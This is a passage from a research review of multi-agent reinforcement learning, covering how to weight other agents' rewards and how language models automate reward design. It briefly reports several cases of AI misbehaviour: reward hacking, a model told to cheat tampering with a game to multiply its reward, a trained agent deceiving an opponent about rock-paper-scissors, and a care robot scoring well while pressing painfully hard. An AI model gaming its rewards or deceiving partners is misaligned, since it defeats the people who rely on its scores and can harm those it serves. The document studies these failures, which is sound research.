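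Success with the policy gradient method remained erratic. The value of dropping the key depends on what the partner does with it, and the partner is still learning. Malenfant and Richards therefore derived a correction to each update that accounts for how the shared reward changes with the partner's policy. A simpler version, which they call self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of the partner's because both agents have the same best policy.

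In runs of 26,000 episodes, self-correction gave steadier results than the uncorrected method or LOLA, an earlier technique that requires access to the partner's policy. The size of the self-correction term had a correlation of 0.996 with the success rate, but a close relationship is expected because the term is calculated from the shared reward. The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded and that the two agents' policies are independent, so the experiments support the correction better than the derivation does. The method also needs a designer who can separate the individual part of the reward from the shared part beforehand.

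The researchers also changed the rewards, using policy gradient agents that could see their last action. When agents received only the shared reward, and nothing for opening their own doors, success dropped severely. The individual reward had evidently helped agents reach the shared one, since they must learn to use the key before giving it away can do any good.

Giving an agent a reward of 1 the first time it dropped the key after opening its door made success rise faster, though the agents still struggled. Penalising it for each step it kept the key after opening its door had the opposite effect, and the agents seemed to avoid the key. The penalty was at least 0.5 per step, so holding the key for even one step cancelled the reward for opening the door.

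## Setting the weight on others' welfare

In the key experiment, agents learned best from a mixture of individual and shared reward. Any such mixture needs a weight, λ, and a value that works well in one environment may not work in another. The value that produces cooperation depends on what is at stake, and even on the units in which the designer records each agent's rewards.

### The prisoner's dilemma

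In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. A selfish player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that each player maximises its own payoff plus λ times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth R + λR = 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth T + λS = 5. The player therefore cooperates if λ is at least

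(T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3, or about 0.67

If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ, so cooperating is better once the weight λ exceeds 0.25. Above 0.67, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If a designer chooses a value between the two, such as 0.5, each agent does better by defecting when its partner cooperates and by cooperating when its partner defects.

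If T rises from 5 to 5.5, the threshold rises to 0.83. Agents with a λ of 0.7 always cooperate when T is 5 but take advantage of a cooperative partner when T is 5.5, even though the only change is a 10% increase in one payoff.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures the same thing with a game's self-interest level. Each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, and the level is the largest s that still resolves the dilemma. With two players, λ equals (1 − s)/s, so the level is 0.6 when T is 5 and about 0.55 when T is 5.5. In games with n players, the level can be anywhere between 1/n and 1.

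### A common unit

Suppose the designer now records the second player's payoffs as 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Only the scale has changed, so a selfish player would behave as before. But the first player's threshold is now (5 − 3) / (0.3 − 0), or about 6.7, and the second player's is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. If both have a λ of 0.7, the first always defects and earns 5 each time, while the second always cooperates and earns nothing.

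So λ works like an exchange rate, and it has no meaning until the agents' rewards are in a common unit. In a simulator where everyone collects the same apples, the designer can count apples. Two people's satisfaction has no such unit and, as we saw, their behaviour doesn't reveal one. Methods that infer λ from behaviour therefore have to assume a unit, and so does anyone who weighs a user's interests against a bystander's.

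One way to remove the scale is to use logarithms. In Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, each agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then stable in the prisoner's dilemma if the weight is at least

log(T/R) / log(R/S)

The threshold depends only on ratios of payoffs, so recording one player's payoffs at a tenth of their size doesn't change it. But a logarithm needs a positive number, and S is 0 in our example. The threshold is 0.29 if the designer adds 1 to every payoff, and 0.55 if the designer adds 10. The designer no longer has to choose a common unit, but has to decide where zero lies for each agent.

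### Equal weights

When the units are comparable, there is a good case for setting λ to 1. Every agent then acts on the group's total reward, so it gains by cooperating whenever that raises the total. The designer doesn't need to know T. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is below 1 whenever two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator do. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the argument to Markov games. If each of n agents keeps 1/n of its reward and shares out the rest, cooperative policies are preferable because they increase the total.

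This works if the designer wants the highest total and doesn't mind who gets it. It also requires the other agents to share in the same way, or at least not to take advantage of one that does. Even then, the agents may settle on a worse outcome. If P were 2.8 in our example, two players with a λ of 1 would do best if both cooperated. But if both were defecting, neither would gain by switching alone, because the total would fall from 5.6 to 5.

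Learning can fail too, as Xu and colleagues found in Cleanup. In this game, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and no agent can clean and harvest at the same time. Seven agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The researchers think this happened because each agent was rewarded for the others' apples whatever it did. With logarithms and equal weights instead, the group collected about 120 apples and divided them much more evenly.

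Even with logarithms, equal weights were not the best choice. With one learning algorithm, a weight of 0.7 produced the most apples, while a weight of 1 produced the fewest and divided them least equally. With another, 0.5 did best, though training was too unstable to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. The game and the units were the same throughout, so a good weight may also depend on how the agents learn.

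### Weights found by trial and error

Researchers have usually chosen such weights by trying several and keeping the best. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics that penalises agents for inequality in either direction:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − envy weight × (how far the others are ahead of i) − guilt weight × (how far i is ahead of the others)

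Each bracket averages over the other agents, counting an agent that is not ahead as zero. The formula subtracts one agent's reward from another's, so it also needs a common unit. The researchers tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

They tested the two terms in groups of five, in Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, apples regrow faster where more are left, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

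Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty quickly by cleaning, since this creates apples for the others. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Envy did nothing for cooperation in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining those who took too many, although the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

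Hughes and colleagues describe the success as "task-conditional". A designer would have to know which kind of concern a new game calls for before tuning its weight. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group had to be guilty for cooperation to last.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided, called its social value orientation. They express the actual division as an angle:

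θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent's reward is what it earns minus w times the difference between the actual angle and the agent's target angle.

The researchers chose w separately for each game by testing groups of pure altruists, whose target is 90°. The best value was 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then trained populations of 30 agents, giving every agent the same target in some populations and mixing targets in others. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same amount.

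| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Pure altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup the mixed population earned more than three times as much as pure altruists. Among pure altruists, a few agents ended up with most of the reward, because some agents have to take what the others give away. Agents rewarded for an equal division earned almost nothing in Cleanup, possibly because rewards are also equal when every agent earns very little. McKee and colleagues leave open how to find the best mixture for a given environment.

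The angle solves only part of the problem with units. Doubling everyone's rewards doesn't change the angle, but it halves the penalty relative to the reward from apples, so w would have to double to compensate. And if the designer records one of two agents' rewards at a tenth of their size, an equal split gives an angle of 84° for that agent and 6° for the other.

In OpenAI Five, the weight had a different purpose. The five heroes on a Dota 2 team win or lose together, so the designers knew that they eventually wanted every hero to value the team's rewards equally. They called the weight "team spirit", written τ:

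hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

Because the average includes the hero's own reward, a teammate's reward counts about 8 per cent as much as the hero's own when τ is 0.3, about 44 per cent as much when τ is 0.8, and equally when τ is 1.

The designers started τ at 0.3 because a hero that shares fully in its teammates' rewards gets a noisy signal about its own actions, which makes basic skills harder to learn. They raised τ to 1 during training. In a second run, called Rerun, they raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, and the system matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1. So even in a single game with an obvious final value, the most useful weight changed as the agents improved.

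*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not claim that these settings were the best possible. The team adjusted them when progress slowed and lacked the resources to test each change in a separate experiment. The starting value carried over to the second run, but both runs were of the same game.

### Evolving the weights

A search algorithm can do the tuning instead. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave each agent two neural networks. A policy network chose the agent's actions, and a small reward network turned all the players' recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. Reinforcement learning trained the policy networks, while an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to their parameters.

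The results depended on how the algorithm measured success. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which the algorithm scored by that agent's earnings. These networks tended to end up rewarding selfish behavior, and the groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks. In the other version, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which the algorithm scored by the group's total earnings. These groups did as well as those with hand-tuned inequity aversion in both Cleanup and Harvest.

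Different networks evolved for the two games. In Cleanup, the agents needed little more than a reward for seeing others rewarded. In Harvest, the network combined two terms with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest was necessary to stop other agents from taking too many apples. The method therefore replaces the designer's search, but it has to be run again for each game.

The search also needs an outer objective, the quantity used to score the weights. Here that was the sum of everyone's rewards, so the designer had already chosen to weight everyone equally at that level and assumed that their rewards shared a common unit. The reward networks were also given every player's exact rewards.

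Individual reward networks did succeed when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another. But the researchers had to define cooperativeness differently for each game, as time spent cleaning in Cleanup and as earning less than the average in Harvest.

### Agents that pay one another

Agents that don't value each other's rewards can also cooperate if they pay each other for help. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment of slightly more than 2 makes it worthwhile to cooperate whatever the partner does.

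Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that sends a reward of 1, split among the agents in range. They compared three rules for giving. Under the first, the giver loses what it gives. Under the second, each agent has a separate budget of 40 per episode. Under the third, each agent earns 1 unit of budget for every two apples it collects. Each agent learned to increase its own rewards, including gifts it received, and there was no group objective.

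Without gifts, the agents learned to take all the apples and earned very little between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, before they recovered. The two budget rules made no difference. When gifts reduced the giver's own reward, the agents avoided the slump and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

This doesn't necessarily mean they rewarded each other for restraint. Agents in this game can also shoot one another with a laser, which removes the target for 25 steps. All the groups eventually protected the apples by keeping enough competitors out of the game, and the groups whose gifts reduced the giver's own reward started shooting earlier. The rule that worked also assumes that a gift is worth as much to the receiver as to the giver, so it still needs a common unit.

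A payment often takes effect only after the recipient has learned from it, possibly many episodes later. An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't connect the two. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this by training a separate incentive network for each agent:

1. The agents play an episode, and each incentive network pays the other agents according to what they do.
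2. Each recipient updates its policy, using the payments as well as its own rewards.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each payer calculates how its payments changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own earnings. It then adjusts its incentive network accordingly.

The outer objective is the payer's own earnings from the game, minus a cost for the payments. It doesn't include the group's total, but the groups still did nearly as well as possible. In a game called Escape Room, one player can earn 10 by leaving through a door if another gives up 1 to pull a lever, and two agents together earned close to the maximum of 9. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total approached that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward.

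The rewards that agents give others in these experiments are training signals, though, so an agent that receives them may be worse off in the game itself. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their reward-giving agents with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the learner came to cooperate while the reward-giving agent defected. The learner got the game's worst payoff, −3, and the reward-giving agent got the best, 0. Recipients could not refuse a reward.

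The method doesn't remove all the tuning either. The researchers manually set the maximum reward one agent could give another, at 3 for the prisoner's dilemma and 2 for the other two games, so that it could outweigh what the recipient would lose by cooperating. That loss is measured in the recipient's reward units, so a designer who rescaled the recipient's rewards would have to rescale the maximum too.

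### A weight that depends on the partner

An agent that puts a fixed positive weight λ on its partner's reward keeps valuing that reward even if the partner exploits the agent. Advantage Alignment lets the weight change with how the partner has behaved. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for language models.

An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent could have expected on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

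own advantage now + c × γ × (partner's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

where c is a number that the designer sets. If things have gone well for the agent so far, the last bracket is positive and training favours actions that also benefit the partner. If they have gone badly, it is negative and training favours actions that harm the partner. The agent's objective is still its own long-term reward. The method assumes that the partner's future choices will depend on how the agent treats it.

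The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on three games. In one, called Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Rock-paper-scissors determines who gets which value, but each player starts out knowing only its own hand. The players exchange messages, and then both propose how many coins to take. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50 per round.

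| Pair of agents | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards (λ = 1) did almost perfectly with each other, but when paired with a selfish agent, they earned less than selfish agents earn with each other. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment accepted less than the best possible result in return for protection against selfish partners. They weren't entirely fair, since they also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

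The Advantage Alignment agent remained protected from exploitation when its partner could learn. A new agent trained to maximise its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

Training still requires access to the partner's advantages, and so to its rewards, although the finished model doesn't. The right value of c also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both players' rewards by ten makes the first term ten times larger but the second term 100 times larger, so the designer would have to divide c by ten to keep the same balance. With c at zero, every run ended in greedy play, as did two of the eight runs with the full method. When Piche and colleagues used the same prompt and training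 settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model began to produce malformed output.

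## Writing a reward for each new environment

Besides the single number that weights others' welfare, a full reward involves many choices, such as which events to count and what each is worth. The designer may have to make these choices again for every new environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues were referring to this work when they named manual tuning as the second obstacle. Researchers have since measured how well people do it and used language models to do much of it.

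### Write, train, watch, correct

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does, then correct the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares ways of automating this loop.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines ten publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of factors that seemed to matter, then changed the factors or their weights until the algorithm learned to drive in a way that satisfied them.

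Only one of the ten publications fully specified the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt and the length of a time step. These details can decide whether a reward works. A team that reused a reward without knowing its discount factor, for example, could get the opposite of the behaviour it wanted. In the door game, adding 0.1 to the copied reward for each step on the switch gave the helper a reason to keep the recipient out when the discount factor, γ, was 0.95. At γ = 0.8, the same reward produces a helpful agent, because standing on the switch forever is worth only 0.5, while letting the recipient through after eight steps is worth about 0.58.

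### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do with this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and was hungry whenever it hadn't eaten on the previous step. The aim was for the agent to spend as few of its 200 steps as possible hungry.

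Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers: the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The values 0, 0, 1 and 1 were correct because they count the steps without hunger, and every available algorithm could learn from them. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added hints of their own. They tried about four reward functions on average.

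The researchers then worked out the best policy under each participant's final reward. 83 per cent of the rewards led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. Although these numbers look sensible as ratings of each situation, an agent earns more by staying at the water and drinking, which gives it 0.3 on most steps, than by going to eat. In the 4 × 4 grid, the food can be nine steps from the water, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty again. Most participants (83 per cent) rated situations in this way at some point, but only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards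 add up over time.

A reward can also work with one training method and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. With one reward, agents spent about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

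The participants' rewards had the same weakness. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had passed over a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a difference of only four steps per 200-step attempt, so some of these cases were probably minor, but others were serious. One participant gave up a reward that produced 138,000 steps without hunger for one that produced 1,000.

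An hour is short, and experienced engineers might do better than students. But the reward function consisted of only four numbers, and the researchers told participants exactly how to measure success, which the designer of a helper often has to work out as well.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same problem, that a reward may work in the environments its designer had in mind and fail elsewhere. It proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment it was written for.

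In one example, a designer wants a robot to fetch gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer thinks only of dirt and grass, so the reward omits lava, which in effect gives it a value of zero. On a new map, the robot drives through lava if that is the shortest way to the gold.

Inverse reward design uses the Boltzmann model again, but now the "action" is the designer's choice of a reward:

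P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well an agent trained on the written reward would score on the intended reward in the original environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward the designer might have intended. Since the original environment contained no lava, V is the same whatever lava is worth to the designer. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava's value as it was before.

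A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut crosses two cells of lava, and going round loses 0.6 in reward for the extra travel. If the robot thinks a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10, the average is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, in which the robot can, for example, choose the route whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. The shortcut could lose 20 in reward, so the robot goes round. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce both harmful side effects and reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend.

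A helper could use the same reasoning. Suppose a designer rewards the helper for standing on a switch that opens a door, so that the recipient can reach an apple on the other side. This behaviour would satisfy both a designer who wants the recipient to get the apple and one who just wants the helper on the switch. If the apple later moves to the recipient's side of the door, only the second designer still needs the helper on the switch. The helper can recognise that its reward no longer settles what to do, and ask. Somebody still has to answer, but only when the old reward has become ambiguous.

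A cautious helper that avoids everything the designer didn't mention will miss new ways to help, because it will avoid a new drawbridge as well as lava. The method also assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in its original environment. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the approach, since many rewards worked in some layouts and not in others. But 17 per cent of their participants' rewards failed even in the easy layouts, often because people rated each situation separately. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, and Booth and colleagues suggest that a better version would account for this habit.

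Other methods help the designer gather more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these into a probability distribution over the reward they intended. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for new environments in which to test a written reward. With a simulated designer, this produced better rewards than choosing test environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful test was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which seemed easy but made the self-driving car crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks whether a reward ranks behaviours in the same order as a person does, though the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

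### Eureka

All of these methods leave a person writing rewards. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which the language model GPT-4 does the writing. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes a batch of reward functions as computer programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with each reward.
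3. A task score, such as how fast a robot runs, ranks the trained agents. The reward that produced the best agent survives.
4. The model receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch of variations on it.

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, particularly for groups of agents. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

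Advocates of using language models to write rewards give three reasons. First, ordinary language expresses aims such as "collaborate efficiently" better than a weighted sum does, and the same sentence can apply to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital. Second, a language model can revise the reward without an engineer whenever the agents find a loophole or their circumstances change. Third, people who can't read code can check an aim written in ordinary language.

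If the first claim is right, it largely removes the problem of tuning for each environment. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from single agents, and they propose five experiments to fill the gap. One would compare generated rewards with expert-written ones on tasks for several agents, another would reuse a single instruction in four unrelated settings, and a third would increase the number of agents from 2 to 50. They predict that the human effort required will stay constant as the group grows. The paper gives designs and expected outcomes for these experiments, but no results.

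They also point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. These are quite different instructions for a helper, and a language model will have to pick one.

A more basic difficulty is that a person has to define the task score Eureka needs in step 3. Su and colleagues cite a later system, CARD, as evidence that the loop can run without people, because they describe a language model judging whether the agents' behaviour matches the aim. But according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD checks at this step whether a new reward gives higher scores to recorded successes than to recorded failures, so the recordings must already be sorted into successes and failures. In that paper, the implementation of CARD relied on the environment's own success signal, and where there was none, every reward passed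 the check.

### Letting the model define success

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) tries to remove this dependence. Its system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the robot and its task. A language model writes candidate rewards and three programs to evaluate the trained agents. Each program selects the best-performing agent, and the system makes the final choice by majority vote.

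They ran the search ten times on each of five simulated tasks. Each search had five rounds of improvement, with eight candidates per round. They then trained new agents with each search's final reward, using four new random seeds, and scored the agents with measures they had written themselves. The hand-written rewards in the table came with the simulator.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Average of ten searches | Best of ten searches |
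|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Hover at a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Run on four legs (speed, higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Run on two legs (speed, higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet (share of steps open, higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average LEARN-Opt search did worse than the hand-written reward on every task. The same was true of Eureka, which the researchers ran for comparison. The best of ten LEARN-Opt searches beat the hand-written reward on four tasks, though only narrowly on hovering.

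But the researchers identified the best search with their own measures, which LEARN-Opt was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone without such measures would have ten finished rewards and no reliable way to choose among them. Choosing the best search by the same scores reported in the table also makes it look somewhat better than it is. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt their measures from the start, the average speed in the four-legged task rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the average hovering error fell from 0.75 to 0.46, but pole balancing got slightly worse.

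The model in these tests, gpt-4.1-nano, was small, but rewards from almost all the other models tested also averaged below the hand-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and still found large differences between candidate rewards. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to success 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did. All eight had passed the checks for coding errors, so only training an agent with each one revealed the difference.

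The same paper compares six published methods on up to 21 robotics tasks. REvolve did best on most groups of tasks, but the others performed about equally well. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as including the environment's code in the prompt, and only four clearly helped. Five of the 30 were the researchers' own ideas, and only one of those clearly helped. People's intuitions about how to automate reward design seem no more reliable than their intuitions about rewards.

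### Two cooks and a count of soups

Urgun and Gungor (2026) ran an experiment that partly matches the first one Su and colleagues proposed. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, they used a language model to write rewards for two agents that cook together in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. The agents share a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver and get nothing for the steps in between. Learning algorithms often fail when rewards are this rare.

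The language model wrote programs that give each cook additional rewards for intermediate progress. These rewards could differ between the two cooks, for example when one has to pass ingredients to the other. The researchers trained a pair of cooks with each program, then told the model how strongly the cooks' actions depended on each other, how similar their additional rewards were, and whether one cook received most of them. Only the reward from delivered soups determined which program was kept.

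The search consisted of two rounds with four programs each. The table shows the average number of soups per attempt in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Shared reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

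The gains are large, but they are measured against a baseline with no additional rewards. They show that additional rewards written by a language model can be much better than none, but not how they compare with a good engineer's. The comparison is also between the best of several programs and a single baseline, and the paper reports how much results varied between attempts but not between training runs.

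The selection rule is useful for training helpers. The programs' rewards don't follow the potential-based formula, so they could change which behaviour is best. For example, a program could reward the cooks for hoarding onions, but those cooks would deliver few soups, so the rule would reject the program. A designer could apply the same rule to the door game by having a language model propose bonuses for the helper and keeping only those that get the recipient more apples.

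### Programs for social dilemmas

Language models can also write the agents' behaviour directly instead of writing a reward. In Gallego (2026), *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes one program that controls all ten agents in a game, is shown their results, and revises the program three times. One of the games is a version of Cleanup in which an agent loses 1 point each time it cleans the river.

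In one condition, the model received only the agents' average reward. In the other, it also received four measures from earlier research: efficiency (the group's total reward per step), equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents are still earning rewards) and peace (how many agents are active rather than knocked out by others). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the additional measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37. Each condition had only three runs, and for Gemini the two conditions' ranges overlapped. The measures made little difference to efficiency in Gathering, a simpler game about sharing apples.

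Gallego's explanation is that opposite mistakes can produce the same average reward. A group with two cleaners and a group with seven might both earn an average of 100 per agent, the first because a dirty river leaves it with too few apples and the second because it wastes effort on cleaning. The average doesn't show whether to add or remove cleaners. But low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much, because the cleaners bear the cost while the others eat. Given these two measures, the language model wrote programs that assigned more cleaners when pollution rose.

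In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 edits the instructions, feedback and tools given to the model that writes the program. It can't change the objective or the code that checks the results. A person chose the objective in advance, either the group's total reward or the reward of its worst-off member.

In Cleanup with Gemini, optimising for the total and optimising for the worst-off agent led to almost the same efficiency, 3.20 and 3.16, compared with 1.93 for the hand-designed system. But equality was 0.55 when optimising for the total and 0.98 when optimising for the worst-off agent, who then earned 290 when the average was about 316. Every run that optimised for the worst-off agent added an explicit fairness rule, usually a cleaning rota, and no run that optimised for the total did, though only four runs used the worst-off objective.

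The automated researcher worked out how to share the cleaning only when someone had decided that the worst-off agent mattered. A designer makes the same decision when choosing how to weight different agents' welfare. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* acknowledges that the games also make cooperation easier than it would be among independent agents. One program controls every agent, so none can decide to leave the cleaning to the others.

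Any single measure can also be satisfied in a useless way. A rival method, which edits only the instructions, was used to optimise for the worst-off agent. One result was a group in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate, with a perfect equality score of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87. In a separate test for *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the game. Some multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures. The ordinary runs showed no sign of such cheating.

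### Measuring whether the recipient benefited

Writing reward code and trying out variants has become cheap. Su and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents. Training agents to test the variants costs more, but it takes computer time rather than an expert's time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a search that trained 40 agents on a simulated care task took about 7.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

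The designer still needs a trusted way to tell whether the recipient benefited. This measure can be much simpler than a reward because it only has to rank trained agents and doesn't have to guide an untrained one. For example, whether the recipient got the apple is a poor training signal early in training, but it is enough to choose between two trained helpers. It also stays the same if a drawbridge replaces the door. When the recipient's reward is available, as it is in a simulator, language models can therefore do most of the tuning that Franzmeyer and colleagues warned about.

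When an environment's official score isn't available, a model can sometimes judge success instead. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a method called ERA-U, in which Claude Opus 5 looks at 20 still images from each attempt and rates how well the agent completed the task. ERA-U never uses the official score, yet it ranked above five of the six published methods overall, including most of those that did.

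This works best when success is visible. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. On tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.78. On Assistax's care tasks for a robot arm, the correlation was only 0.36. They rated these clips 0.45 out of 1 on average, while the measured score was 0.24. The arm often held a plausible position near the person, and at that distance the raters couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target.

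The model's ratings were least accurate for the best agents, where they differed from the official score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Relying on such a judge will therefore make it harder for a search to improve an agent that is already fairly good.

The official scores have gaps too. In Assistax's scratching task, one robot was trained with a reward that a language model had written. It earned at least 75 per cent of the official reward, even though at one point it pressed on the person's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for the person's preferences, but that reward exists only because the designers had thought about how a person would want to be scratched. For a new care task, someone would have to think about what the person would want and find a way to measure it.

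## Learned helpfulness rewards for language models

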